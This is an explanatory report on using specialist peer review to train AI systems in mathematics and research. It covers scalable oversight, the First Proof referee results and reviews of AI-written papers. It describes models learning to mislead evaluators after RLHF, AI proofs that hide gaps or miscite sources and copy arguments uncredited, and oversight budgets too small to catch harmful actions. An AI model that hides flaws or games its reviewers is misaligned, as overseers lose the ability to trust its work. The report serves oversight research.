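# Expert Peer Review as Supervision for AI in Mathematics and Research

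## What is expert review as a form of supervision, and when is it needed?

Expert review is a specialist's written assessment of one piece of work, modelled on a journal referee's report. It gives reasons and usually ends with a verdict, which is a grade or a recommendation such as accept, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. One proposal in AI alignment is to train AI systems using such reviews. Specialists would read a small number of a model's proofs, research plans or papers in depth, and developers would turn their reviews into a training signal. The proposal is part of work on scalable oversight, the problem of judging AI outputs well when they are too difficult or too numerous for people to check directly. No developer appears to have published a run that trained a frontier model on human referee reports, so the evidence so far covers only parts of the method.

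### How human judgement trains a model

The proposal modifies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that became widely known with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preferences, typically by having a rater pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and train a second model, the reward model, on many such choices to give any answer a numerical score. Finally, the first model, called the policy, writes new answers, the reward model gives each one a score, called the reward, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

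Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any difference to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting r to the recorded choices gives high scores to whatever raters tend to pick, for whatever reason. Lambert calls the resulting signal at best a proxy and warns of over-optimisation, where past some point in training the proxy's score keeps rising while the outputs get worse by the judgement it stands in for. A model trained to imitate expert reviews is a proxy grader, which supplies the reward for all the outputs that no expert reads.

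Some tasks need no rater because a program can check the output. It can compare a numerical answer with the known one, run a unit test on code, or check a formal proof, which is written in a language such as Lean that lets software verify every step. A reward from such an automatic check is called a verifiable reward. Most research can't be checked this way. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) call such domains "fuzzy", meaning that experts can still supply good judgements, but only for a small number of outputs.

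### A proof with one false lemma

Suppose page four of a ten-page proof contains a false lemma, an auxiliary result on which the main argument rests. According to the lemma, a single number bounds every function in a certain infinite family. In fact each function has its own bound, but no number bounds them all, as with the constant functions 1, 2, 3 and so on. Pages five to ten use the common bound throughout, so the theorem remains unproved even though every line on those pages follows from the lemma.

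A rater from outside the field might compare this proof with a second proof of the same theorem that avoids the lemma by using three ugly pages of estimates. The rater can check whether the notation is consistent, whether the prose is confident and whether the last line answers the question. The flawed proof does at least as well on all three, and it is shorter. Its flaw is in one sentence on page four, which only a reader who knows how such families behave would doubt.

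A rater who does little better than chance supplies very little information about which of two proofs is correct. If either proof is equally likely to be the correct one, a rater who picks it with probability p supplies 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). To take two made-up accuracies, a rater who is right 55% of the time supplies about 0.007 bits per comparison, while one who is right 90% of the time supplies about 0.53, more than seventy times as much. Seventy-odd of the less accurate raters could make up the difference only if their errors were independent, and here they aren't, because all the raters read the same fluent text. If that fluency pulls their accuracy below 50%, adding more raters makes their combined judgment less reliable.

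*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found something similar on easier material. After RLHF, evaluators of question-answering and programming tasks approved more outputs, though the outputs were not necessarily more correct, and the evaluators accepted wrong ones substantially more often. The models tested are old by now, but a model that writes better can presumably persuade more easily.

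The false lemma also resembles what specialists see in AI-written mathematics. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that referees in First Proof, a benchmark built on unpublished research problems, repeatedly met proofs that treated routine parts meticulously and glossed over the hardest steps. Very few such steps are enough to make a proof fail. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) counts 24 errors across 13 flawed proofs from that benchmark, an average of fewer than two per proof. A clean report from an AI reader is also weak evidence that a proof is correct. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof that GPT-6 Pro had already repaired once. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify, a checking tool that runs on frontier models, then caught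 an error that broke the proof.

### How journals referee mathematics and experiments

Journal editors have long had to judge work that only a few people can follow. *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (Greiffenhagen, 2023), based on 95 interviews with editors and publishers, reports that leading mathematics journals do this in two steps. The editor first asks a senior mathematician for a "quick opinion" on whether the results, if correct, matter enough for the journal. One editor expected this to take one to five minutes. If the opinion is favourable, the editor looks for a technical referee, often someone younger and less busy, to check that the proofs work.

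That second job is slow. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) reports an average of eight to ten hours per paper, with fifty hours "not unusual" for one interviewee, compared with two to six hours in other disciplines. Editors usually ask for only one report, because they think it wasteful to have two people do the same reading, and for some papers perhaps only five people in the world could do it. An expert referee looks for the main structure of the argument, rarely reading line by line, and turns to the place where earlier attempts got stuck. The referee also reads closely where claims seem too strong for the methods or the level of detail suddenly drops, and believes much of the rest because it is plausible.

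Referees rarely find fatal mistakes. More often they report a gap, meaning a step they cannot follow, and at first nobody knows whether the problem is in the proof or in the referee's understanding. The author usually fills the gap by writing the step out more carefully, but occasionally the attempt fails. When Nick Katz refereed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he sent Wiles many questions. Wiles answered most of them easily, but one exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had attended Wiles's lectures on the same argument without noticing the flaw.

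A referee's report is typically one to five pages long. *A Primer of Mathematical Writing, Second Edition* (2016) advises referees to defend their opinion in detail and to be confident that the paper is correct and important, even if they have not checked everything. A favourable verdict therefore expresses a specialist's considered confidence but does not certify the paper as correct. *Accepted proofs* (2023) similarly says that referees should make a serious effort to verify the details, but that this does not guarantee the paper is right.

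Reviewers in experimental science have to take a paper's apparatus and measurements partly on trust, whereas a mathematics paper contains, at least in principle, what a qualified reader needs to check it. Reviewers of experimental work therefore examine how the authors got their results. *From novice to expert* (Proctor, Abraham and Righi, 2025) tells reviewers in microbiology to look for positive and negative controls, replicates, a sample large enough to detect the effect, and conclusions that go beyond the data. Its model report opens with a summary of the findings and weaknesses, then lists the major points that the authors must fix before publication, and leaves smaller matters for later. The reviewer puts the recommendation in a confidential note to the editor.

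The publisher Springer, in its *Peer Review Policy, Process and Guidance*, expects at least two independent reviewers for primary research. Its editors weigh the reports but are not bound by them. They can reject a paper over a single reviewer's concern, and they should disregard a short, superficial report that recommends a verdict without giving reasons.

Many journals use the same four verdicts: accept, minor revision, major revision and reject. *Guidelines for reviewing manuscripts submitted to Animal Bioscience* lists five criteria, including originality and experimental design, on which reviewers grade a manuscript before they must choose one of these verdicts. A written list of criteria for grading an output, often with weights, is called a rubric. The distinction between minor and major revision is important because it often determines whether the reviewer checks the new version.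 After a request for major revisions at the journal *Life*, authors answer the reviewer's comments point by point and the new version goes back to the reviewer, normally for no more than two rounds, according to *A Critical Assessment of the Peer Review Process in Life*. When the problems are smaller, many mathematics referees write that they don't need to see the paper again because they trust the author to fix them.

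### What the proposal borrows from journals

The proposal borrows the specialist reader and the written reasons from peer review. The reasons matter in training because a proxy grader given only "reject" learns just that something in a ten-page text was bad. A comment such as "The bound on page four depends on the function" identifies the fault, and the grader could use it on the next proof that makes the same mistake. *Ten simple rules for writing a peer review* asks reviewers for comments like this, which name the precise place and explain why the problem matters, though for the benefit of authors and editors.

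Expert review as supervision also borrows the practice of collecting several independent reports on each output, which is more common in the experimental sciences than in mathematics. With two reports on the same proof, a developer can see how much specialists disagree. Someone then has to turn conflicting reports into one verdict, as a journal editor does.

Expert review of a policy's proofs differs from journal refereeing in volume and speed. A policy can write thousands of proofs while a referee reads one, and mathematics papers typically spend more than a year between preprint and journal publication. Using the verdict as a reward also changes the relationship between author and reader. Greiffenhagen's editors place the main responsibility for correctness on the author, whose reputation suffers if the result is wrong, and none of them suggested that authors leave gaps on purpose. Under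 those conditions, referees can reasonably skim the parts that look plausible. Skimming is riskier in training, because a policy has no comparable reputation to lose and the algorithm reinforces whatever wins approval. If referees skip what looks plausible, errors that look plausible will go unpunished, and training may well produce more of them.

### Outputs too hard to judge and outputs too expensive to judge

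In July 2024 Jan Leike, who had recently worked on alignment at OpenAI, described overseeing capable AI as a yes-or-no classification problem without access to the true answers. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) said that developers could still pay ordinary raters for most judgements, but that this would stop working as tasks got harder. His main hope was that evaluation is easier than generation, so that people could supervise work they could not have produced. However, when OpenAI trained strong models on the labels of weaker ones, the strong models did barely better than the weaker ones at reward modelling. Leike took this as some evidence that RLHF would not scale, though he noted that humans are not small models.

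To find out whether an oversight method works, researchers need someone who knows the right answer. In sandwiching, they test the method on a task where a stronger judge can check the outcome. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) set out the design, with tasks at which specialists succeed while unaided laypeople and current AI systems fail. Its participants answered multiple-choice and reading questions with the help of an unreliable chat assistant, and they did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it. The specialist in such an experiment only checks the result, while in expert review the specialist's judgments provide the training signal. Both depend on a specialist who can judge the work, and Leike pointed out that at some point there will be no better human to hire.

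Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks that discussions of scalable oversight focus too much on AI actions with properties too subtle for any human to understand. He considers another case more central, in which humans could judge any particular action given enough time, but there are too many actions to spend that long on each. For example, a reviewer with a week could trace what a software patch does and whether it opens a security hole, but a company whose agents submit thousands of patches will not spend a week on each one. The reviewer needs to know how good the submitted patch is, but not what the best possible patch would be.

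The second case depends on the per-action oversight budget, the amount of human labour available for each output. Suppose a developer can buy 10,000 hours of mathematicians' time for a training run that produces 100,000 proofs. Spread evenly, that is six minutes per proof, about what an editor expects for a quick opinion, which assumes the proof is correct. Concentrated on 1,000 proofs, it is ten hours each, enough for an ordinary technical report. Refereeing all 100,000 at Greiffenhagen's average would take 800,000 to a million hours. The proofs are equally difficult in each scenario, so only the budget determines whether reviewers find a false lemma.

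Shlegeris applies the same reasoning to danger. He expects much of the risk to come from early transformative systems that are not far above human ability. He finds it implausible that a harmful action by such a system would escape a review that used the project's whole budget, but very plausible that it would escape the review the project can afford. Catching a sufficiently subtle action would cost more than the entire project, so it makes no practical difference whether a review could catch it in principle.

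He also distinguishes throughput from latency. Oversight with low throughput produces too few judgements of a given quality for the money, while oversight with high latency produces them too late. Agents sit idle while they wait for approval, and online training, in which the policy learns from judgements of its own recent outputs, works less well when those judgements are out of date. More referees working in parallel would raise throughput, but each would still need ten hours to review a paper, and by the time the report arrived the policy might no longer write proofs of that kind.

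Expert review chiefly addresses the second case. Specialists judge a few outputs in depth and leave the rest to a proxy grader. This offers little where no specialist could reach a sound verdict in any amount of time. How many tasks fall under the second case depends partly on Leike's premise that judging work is easier than producing it, which is weaker in mathematics than it sounds. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees called good refereeing "almost as hard as writing your own paper", and the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that finding a mistake could take as much insight and luck as finding a proof. Automatic checks can also replace some expert review. Anthropic has announced a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its model Claude wrote in Lean over 11 days, largely on its own. But a proof checker certifies only the statement it is given, so someone still has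 to judge whether that statement is worth proving, and to judge nearly everything in a research plan.

Given the budget, Shlegeris suggests that the best strategy for training early transformative models might be to collect far fewer labels (the individual judgements that training learns from) than developers do today and to spend much more on each. He says this depends on reinforcement learning becoming more sample-efficient as models grow, so that a large model learns more from each judgement than a small one does. If that doesn't happen, 1,000 careful reports may be too few to change the model's behaviour, however good they are.

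## What happens when mathematicians referee AI-written proofs?

The most detailed public record of specialists reviewing AI-written mathematics comes from First Proof, which tests AI systems on problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. In June 2026 its organisers released results from a second batch: ten problems, 39 solutions from four AI systems, reports by 30 referees and an editorial verdict on each solution. Nature called it the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

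The referees read the solutions after the runs had ended, and the organisers used the reports only for evaluation, not to train any model. Still, the reports are probably the best available evidence of what a developer would get by paying mathematicians to review a policy's proofs.

### The ungraded first batch

The project began less formally. In February 2026 Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, set ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for about a week while anyone could attempt the questions. They posted their own solutions on 13 February. They didn't enforce rules on how people used AI or grade the attempts. Participants discussed the attempts on a public forum and reached whatever consensus they could.

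The organisers soon found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to The FAS Current, a Harvard publication, and sometimes couldn't tell how much an AI had done without a mathematician's guidance. OpenAI's entry had both problems. The company said it ran an unreleased model with "limited human supervision", as quoted in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, and its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful. Based on feedback from experts, OpenAI said in one statement that five of its proofs had a high chance of being correct, and in another that six did. Outside mathematicians had meanwhile found possible holes in at least one of the six, The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports. When the organisers themselves tested two public models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, the models produced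 confident proofs of all ten mathematical statements, but only two were correct.

With no assigned referees, it was hard to tell a proof that experts had checked and accepted from one that nobody had read closely enough to refute. The organisers designed the second batch to remove that ambiguity.

### How the second batch worked

This time the organisers ran every test themselves. Contributors supplied problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages, which another expert refereed first. They also tried each candidate problem on several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of those models solved any of the ten problems on the final list. Because the problems were screened this way, pass rates on an ordinary sample of research questions might well be higher.

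Three of the four systems were harnesses, meaning code that calls publicly available models many times: ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University; the UCLA Moonshot Harness; and Momus, from Princeton. The fourth was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given one prompt per problem. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness also mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro, while Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had 24 hours for the whole problem set, and nobody could intervene after the start. The organisers turned down offers to test a more advanced internal model because they wanted results for systems the public could use.

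The 30 referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days in June. Problem authors had suggested their names. To keep the review blind, the editors replaced the systems' names with those of animals (Ocelot, Badger, Marmot), and they sent each solution to two or three referees depending on how intricate it looked. Referees could ask each other mathematical questions for clarification but had to judge for themselves. They gave correctness the greatest weight and also commented on novelty, exposition and attribution. Abouzaid and colleagues define four grades, of which the top two count as a pass:

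- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining disagreements are about style.
- **Minor revisions:** the solution has a few errors that are easy to correct.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but repairing its execution would take significant effort.
- **Reject:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

Some referees asked how to distinguish minor from major revisions. The editors told them to imagine that a mathematician with the relevant knowledge had fixed the error or gap. If the referee would be confident enough in that fix not to check it, the grade was minor, and otherwise it was major. Mathematics referees already do something like this when they write that they don't need to see a paper again. Because the grade depends on how much the referee would trust the fix, a one-line gap can call for major revisions if the referee doesn't know how anyone would fill it. The rule is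 also based on a human making the fix, so a grade of minor revisions doesn't imply that the model that wrote the proof could fix it.

The editors also required that a comprehensible and mathematically correct solution be rated no lower than minor revisions, however poor its exposition or citations.

### Results and costs

| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA harness | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
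| 1. Computability theory | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | minor | reject | reject | reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 5. Stochastic differential equations | flawless | reject | reject | reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | no submission | flawless | flawless | reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | flawless | minor | flawless | minor |
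| 8. Matroids and tropical geometry | reject | major | reject | reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | major | reject | major | reject |
| Passes | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Cost of model use | $3,186 | $4,799 | $117 | $1,014 (estimate) |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, five of them as essentially flawless. The 17 covered seven of the ten problems. Another three solutions needed major revisions, and the editors rejected the remaining 19. No system solved Problem 4, which concerns how far a map between four-dimensional boxes must stretch areas. ProofCouncil came closest, with some real progress beyond the literature. It reduced the problem to a complicated inequality but gave no reason to believe the inequality was true.

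Two of the totals may be too low. ProofCouncil has no entry for Problem 6 because errors in OpenAI's interface lasted longer than the system's timeout. The editors thought it plausible that the system would otherwise have earned the top grade, which is presumably why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system with "six or seven" problems. Momus's developers reported signs that a timeout or a software fault had corrupted their run, so its single pass may understate what it can do.

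Higher spending did not reliably lead to more passes. The UCLA harness cost about 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil passed two problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed, Problems 3 and 5, and spent $712 and $313 on them against ChatGPT's $16 and $11. But it spent the most on Problem 4, where the referees rejected its $951 solution. These sums exclude the modest research funding that the organisers gave the referees. A ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solution cost about $12 on average, so generating another proof is cheap compared with having an expert review it.

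### How often the referees disagreed

The editors' summaries openly describe a split over the grade for only two of the 39 solutions. The individual recommendations contain more. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, tabulate all 100 of them, and on that list the referees of nine solutions gave different grades. (For two of the nine, the UCLA and ChatGPT solutions to Problem 1, the editors wrote that every referee had asked for minor revisions, which would bring the number down to seven.)

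Referees of the same solution never differed by more than one grade. They disagreed on whether a solution should pass in only one case, the UCLA solution to Problem 7, where two referees asked for minor revisions and one for major revisions. In their summary, the editors treat the mathematics as correct but describe the text as far too long and say it never defines a key word, so the dispute seems to have been mostly about the writing.

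Much of the agreement was about bad proofs, though. The referees unanimously rejected 17 solutions. Of the 22 that at least one referee graded higher than reject, the referees disagreed on the grade for nine. For another four, every referee chose minor revisions, but for different reasons. Some reported a mathematical error or gap, while others reported only faulty citations. Because the referees were in one building and could talk, their judgements may have been closer than those of referees who never meet.

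The editors' decisions depended on more than the referees' grades. On Problem 7, the solutions by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Momus each received one recommendation of "essentially flawless" and two of "minor revisions", one for citations and one for mathematics. The editors rated ChatGPT's solution essentially flawless and asked for minor revisions to the one by Momus. One referee had said ChatGPT's was one of the two that read most like a mathematician's writing, whereas the Momus solution used notation that most mathematicians would consider incorrect. On Problem 8, two of ProofCouncil's three referees recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the solution. In both cases, a reward calculated from the referees' grades by formula would have differed from the editors' judgment.

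Another option is to keep only the solutions on which referees agree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* did this when it turned the reports into a test for automatic proof checkers. After also dropping one system whose proofs were full of errors, it had 16 of the 39 solutions left, and only three of those were correct. Filtering for agreement gives cleaner labels, but here it removed most of the passing proofs, which a developer would presumably want a policy to learn from.

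### Correct proofs with missing citations

Problem 1 concerns automorphisms, the rearrangements of a mathematical structure that leave all its relations intact. The question is, roughly, whether a structure can exist in which every automorphism is computable from any description of the structure, but no fixed finite set of elements is enough to define all the automorphisms by simple formulas. Such a structure does exist. Momus tried to prove that it doesn't, and spent most of its text verifying a hypothesis it didn't need. The other three systems produced correct proofs, which all received minor revisions.

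The referees gave quite different reasons for that shared grade. ProofCouncil's solution had only expository faults. One referee found a description in the middle of the remaining strategy "at best misleading", but the proof did not depend on it, and the referee still considered the solution essentially flawless. The solutions from the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro were similar, and both relied on techniques close to those in published papers by Daniel Turetsky and others, which neither cited. A referee called this a "serious and very concerning oversight" if the system had encountered the work, and thought it reasonably likely that it had, because the problem's wording overlaps with the title of one of Turetsky's papers.

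The missing citations also affect how impressive the proofs are. The contributors needed several days to find their example, but one referee pointed out that an expert who knew the literature well could solve the problem in a few hours. A reader without the references would probably credit the systems with an idea that was already in print. Referees also called ChatGPT's exposition the best of the four and perhaps slightly better than a typical human solution, but they found the UCLA solution so pedantic in places that they lost track of the argument. The two grades of minor revisions don't reflect any of these points.

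The omission was worse in Problem 2. Richard Schwartz contributed the problem, which adapts a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he published in 2025. ProofCouncil's solution followed parts of his paper line by line, down to the labels in his diagrams, but never cited it. The UCLA solution cited older work but left out Schwartz, which one referee, evidently Schwartz himself, found "pretty shocking". The editors wrote that ProofCouncil's omission would probably have led a journal to reject a human author immediately. Its proof was correct, however, so under the grading rules it could not receive a grade lower than minor revisions. The second half of ProofCouncil's solution, which built a surprising example out of six triangles, impressed the same referees.

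If developers used these verdicts as a reward, a policy that copied an argument without credit would lose at most one grade. Developers could use the written reports to penalise the copying separately. Referees flagged citation faults in more than half of the 39 solutions. These faults also make a proof harder to check. In ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 9, the bibliography lists the right references, but the text calls the results "standard" without saying which reference contains them, so the referees had to work out what supported each step.

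### A false lemma and three different rejections

Problem 3 is easier to state. Toss several coins, each of which lands heads with probability p, and give each coin a weight so that the weights add up to 1. The total weight of the heads is p on average. For which values of p is the chance that the heads weigh at least p in total also at least p, whatever the weights?

Examples with equal weights rule out most large values of p. Take two coins of weight 1/2 and a p between 1/2 and 1. Both coins must land heads to reach the average, which happens with probability p², less than p. With three coins of weight 1/3 and a p between 1/3 and 1/2, at least two must land heads, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, again less than p. This leaves the values up to 1/3, along with 1/2 and 1. The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, suspect that the inequality holds for every p up to 1/3, but they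 could prove it only for p below 10⁻⁴⁶, by linking it to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, an almost 40-year-old problem about how many subsets of a list of numbers have a non-negative sum.

The UCLA solution correctly excluded the large values and handled 1/2 and 1. For the hard range, it relied on a comparison theorem (Lemma 3), but the referees constructed an explicit counterexample to that theorem. The solution presented the lemma and another key estimate as consequences of published work, but neither seems to appear in the cited sources. All three referees recommended rejection.

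ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution had a similar structure and received the same verdict for a different reason. The referees did not refute its main lemma, but they observed that even a slightly weaker version would prove a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is open and probably at least as hard as the one the contributors used, so a citation could hardly settle it. Momus's solution was also rejected. It proved the inequality when p is 1/k for a whole number k, but its argument closely copied a published one without credit, and it incorrectly claimed that 0 was the only other value that works.

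These three rejections would be identical as rewards, but a proof-writing model would need to learn from one that a particular statement is false, from another that a step amounts to an unsolved problem, and from the third that a result is already known and a guess about the remaining cases is wrong. The UCLA report also identifies which half of the solution can be kept.

Even the passing grade on this problem is hard to interpret without the referees' report. ProofCouncil proved the cases 1/k and, 2/k for k of at least 6, which appears to be new. The referees asked it to credit earlier work and mention the conjecture, because the central criterion in its proof is an instance of that conjecture, stated slightly differently. Had ProofCouncil recognised this, it could also have used a known theorem to cover all the very small values of p. The grade of minor revisions reflects a correct and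 partly original contribution, but the question remains partly open for both the contributors and the AI systems.

### Detail in the wrong places

Referees repeatedly found that the AI systems tended to treat routine steps meticulously and pass over the hardest one. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 8 was lucid and covered easy material at length. At the crucial step, it offered one vague paragraph, said that the claim followed by standard arguments, and cited several books and papers that were important in the field but irrelevant to the claim. In Problem 4, the same system cited an earlier paper by the problem's author for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. The rest of the proof followed trivially from this theorem, which the earlier paper does not contain.

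The error in ChatGPT's attempt at Problem 5 is harder to catch. The problem is to determine whether a certain equation with random noise has at most one long-run equilibrium distribution. The key point, stated in the solution itself, is that a property must hold at every starting state, but the cited result gives it only for almost every starting state. This difference of a single word in the citation removes the problem's central difficulty. The editors remarked that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. All three referees found it serious enough to reject the proof.

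Meanwhile, the routine parts could be far too detailed. The UCLA solution to Problem 9, which passed, includes an explanation that (d−1)−b equals d−b−1. A grader who judged thoroughness by length would reward this detail too.

The verdicts also don't show whether a submission admitted a gap or hid it. On Problem 5, the UCLA harness listed conditions that would imply the result and acknowledged that it had not established any of them, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete and unconditional proof. The referees unanimously rejected both. ProofCouncil received the same grade on Problem 4, although it stated clearly that it had not proved the main result. A policy trained only on such verdicts would not be rewarded for admitting that its work was unfinished, and it might do better by hiding the gap, since some referees would presumably miss it.

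### The third batch

The organisers ran a third batch from August to October 2026, with ten new problems and five systems, and released the solutions on 14 October. Jiang and colleagues, several of whom had built the UCLA harness for the second batch, summarise the results. Two or three referees again read each submission, but they now scored correctness on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as correct. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, and Siege (a workflow for Claude Opus 5.5) three. Humanize, which uses open-weight models, solved none. GPT-6 Astra solved the one problem ProofCouncil missed, on geodesic boundaries, with a score of 0.67, so every problem had at least one correct solution.

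On the new scale, a bad proof could score below zero, whereas Siege scored zero on each of the five problems where it declined to submit a proof. Unlike the four grades of the second batch, this scale, if used as a reward, would give a policy some reason to withhold a proof that is probably wrong.

ProofCouncil's rise from six problems to nine is weak evidence about the value of the published reports, because the problems, the scoring and the available models had all changed. The results also give no indication that anyone had trained a system on the earlier reviews.

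Jiang and colleagues also ran their newer system, Ansatz, on both batches without expert referees. In September it recorded ten passes out of ten on the second batch, but one was a partial answer to Problem 3, and the system's own AI verifier had accepted the other nine. The reliability of such acceptance depends on the checker. In a variant where the AI workers reviewed their own intermediate results, they rejected 3 of 831. A separate AI verifier then re-examined a non-random selection of 206 accepted results and rejected 20. On the third batch, Ansatz's verifier accepted solutions to the same nine problems that ProofCouncil solved, but no expert has graded Ansatz's solutions.

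## What can experts judge in AI-written research plans and papers?

The First Proof referees could read each argument in full, but reviewers of experimental work have to take part of it on trust. In AI-written research, that part usually includes the code. A reviewer who has only the paper can check whether the conclusions follow from the tables, but not whether the code produced those numbers or does what the text describes. Even a reviewer who has the code may not have time to rerun it.

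Referees of a proof also start from a problem that someone else has chosen. An AI system that writes a research plan or paper often picks the hypothesis and experiments itself, so the reviewer has to judge those choices too. The verdict combines four judgements, and the reviewer has different evidence for each.

| Judgement | Question | Evidence in a plan | Evidence in a finished paper |
|---|---|---|---|
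| Validity | Does the evidence support the conclusions? | The proposed data, comparisons and measures | The reported results, plus code and data if the reviewer opens them |
| Novelty | Has someone done this already? | The literature, as far as the reviewer knows it | The same, with more detail to compare |
| Importance | Would the result matter to other researchers? | An argument that assumes the experiments succeed | The actual size and scope of the result |
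| Feasibility | Can a team do this with the time, money and data it has? | Cost estimates and experience of similar projects | Mostly settled, since someone has done the work |

Of validity, novelty and importance, only validity can be judged in much the way a referee judges a proof. Evidence of novelty is mostly outside the document. The best evidence of importance is whether other researchers end up using the result, and that may not be known until years after a training run has finished.

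### A favourable review of a paper with faulty data

The Japanese company Sakana AI built a system that proposes hypotheses, writes and runs the code to test them, and writes up the results. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) report submitting three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The workshop's organisers had agreed to the test and told reviewers that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, while the other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as agreed in advance.

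The successful paper tested a way to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts. The method penalised large changes between the network's successive internal representations during training. Experiments on synthetic arithmetic expressions showed no real benefit. The reviewers liked the clear account of this negative result, but asked for a better explanation of why the penalty should help and for tests on other tasks and types of network.

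Yamada and colleagues examined the code and found that the training and test sets overlapped by about 57%. A network can memorize answers to questions it was trained on, so the reported accuracy may not measure what the paper claims. Neither of the two reviews the team had permission to print mentions the overlap. The paper's description of the penalty was also misleading, because the code applied it to the embeddings (the vectors that represent each input symbol), not to the network's hidden states. One of the two reviewers praised the idea of "squeezing" the hidden state, and so was assessing a method the code did not implement. The other recommended acceptance, but chose a confidence rating that means they quite likely missed central parts of the paper.

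If a developer had used those scores as a reward, training would have reinforced whatever led the system to build overlapping datasets, along with what the reviewers liked. A reviewer could have found the overlap by comparing the two datasets, but the usual reviewing procedure did not require this.

The acceptance also gives little idea of how often the system does good work. Yamada and colleagues wanted to know whether the system could produce one paper that passed peer review, so they picked three of about forty generated ideas, ran the full process several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. They put typical acceptance rates at 60–80% for workshops and 20–30% for the main tracks of leading machine learning conferences, and judged that none of their three papers met the main-track standard.

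Other acceptances are hard to interpret because people contributed to the papers. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026), reviewers who didn't know the authors accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system from the Autoscience Institute, but the amount of human input varied. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports that a paper was accepted for a main conference talk at ALIFE 2026 after researchers thoroughly checked and edited the manuscript, and it describes the paper as the work of human researchers who used the system as a tool. A reward based on that acceptance would credit the policy for the researchers' corrections.

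### Reviewers who had worked on the same question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call shadow evaluation. They had AI agents work on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, one of the researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as a conference submission. These reviewers had unusually good evidence for their judgments because they had already spent months on the same problems.

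One question was whether a language model's personality can be described and controlled as a position in a space of traits, by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm for TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should sound only when new data differ from the old in a way that makes the predictions less accurate. The original authors worded the questions for the agents without hinting at promising approaches.

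Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for GPU experiments, and full web access. The organisers fixed a software fault, extended the original deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite, but otherwise left the research to the agents.

The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper received a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1, and the reviewers rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. Their main objections to validity needed no access to the code:

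- The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.
- The alarm the agent recommended instead scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but 0.60 on real changes, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. The main text and the appendix also described its test in incompatible ways.
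- The personality agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait largely by counting words typical of it. David Africa, the other reviewer, called the measure "potentially circular". He also thought the agent had hand-picked its five main traits.

Judging novelty took more specialised knowledge. Nguyen recognised the recommended alarm as either an existing method or a fraction of another, depending on which of the paper's two descriptions was right. He also knew from his own work that the internal signals the agent had tried don't help. Failed attempts like these often go unpublished, so an outside reviewer would probably have had to rely on the agent's report.

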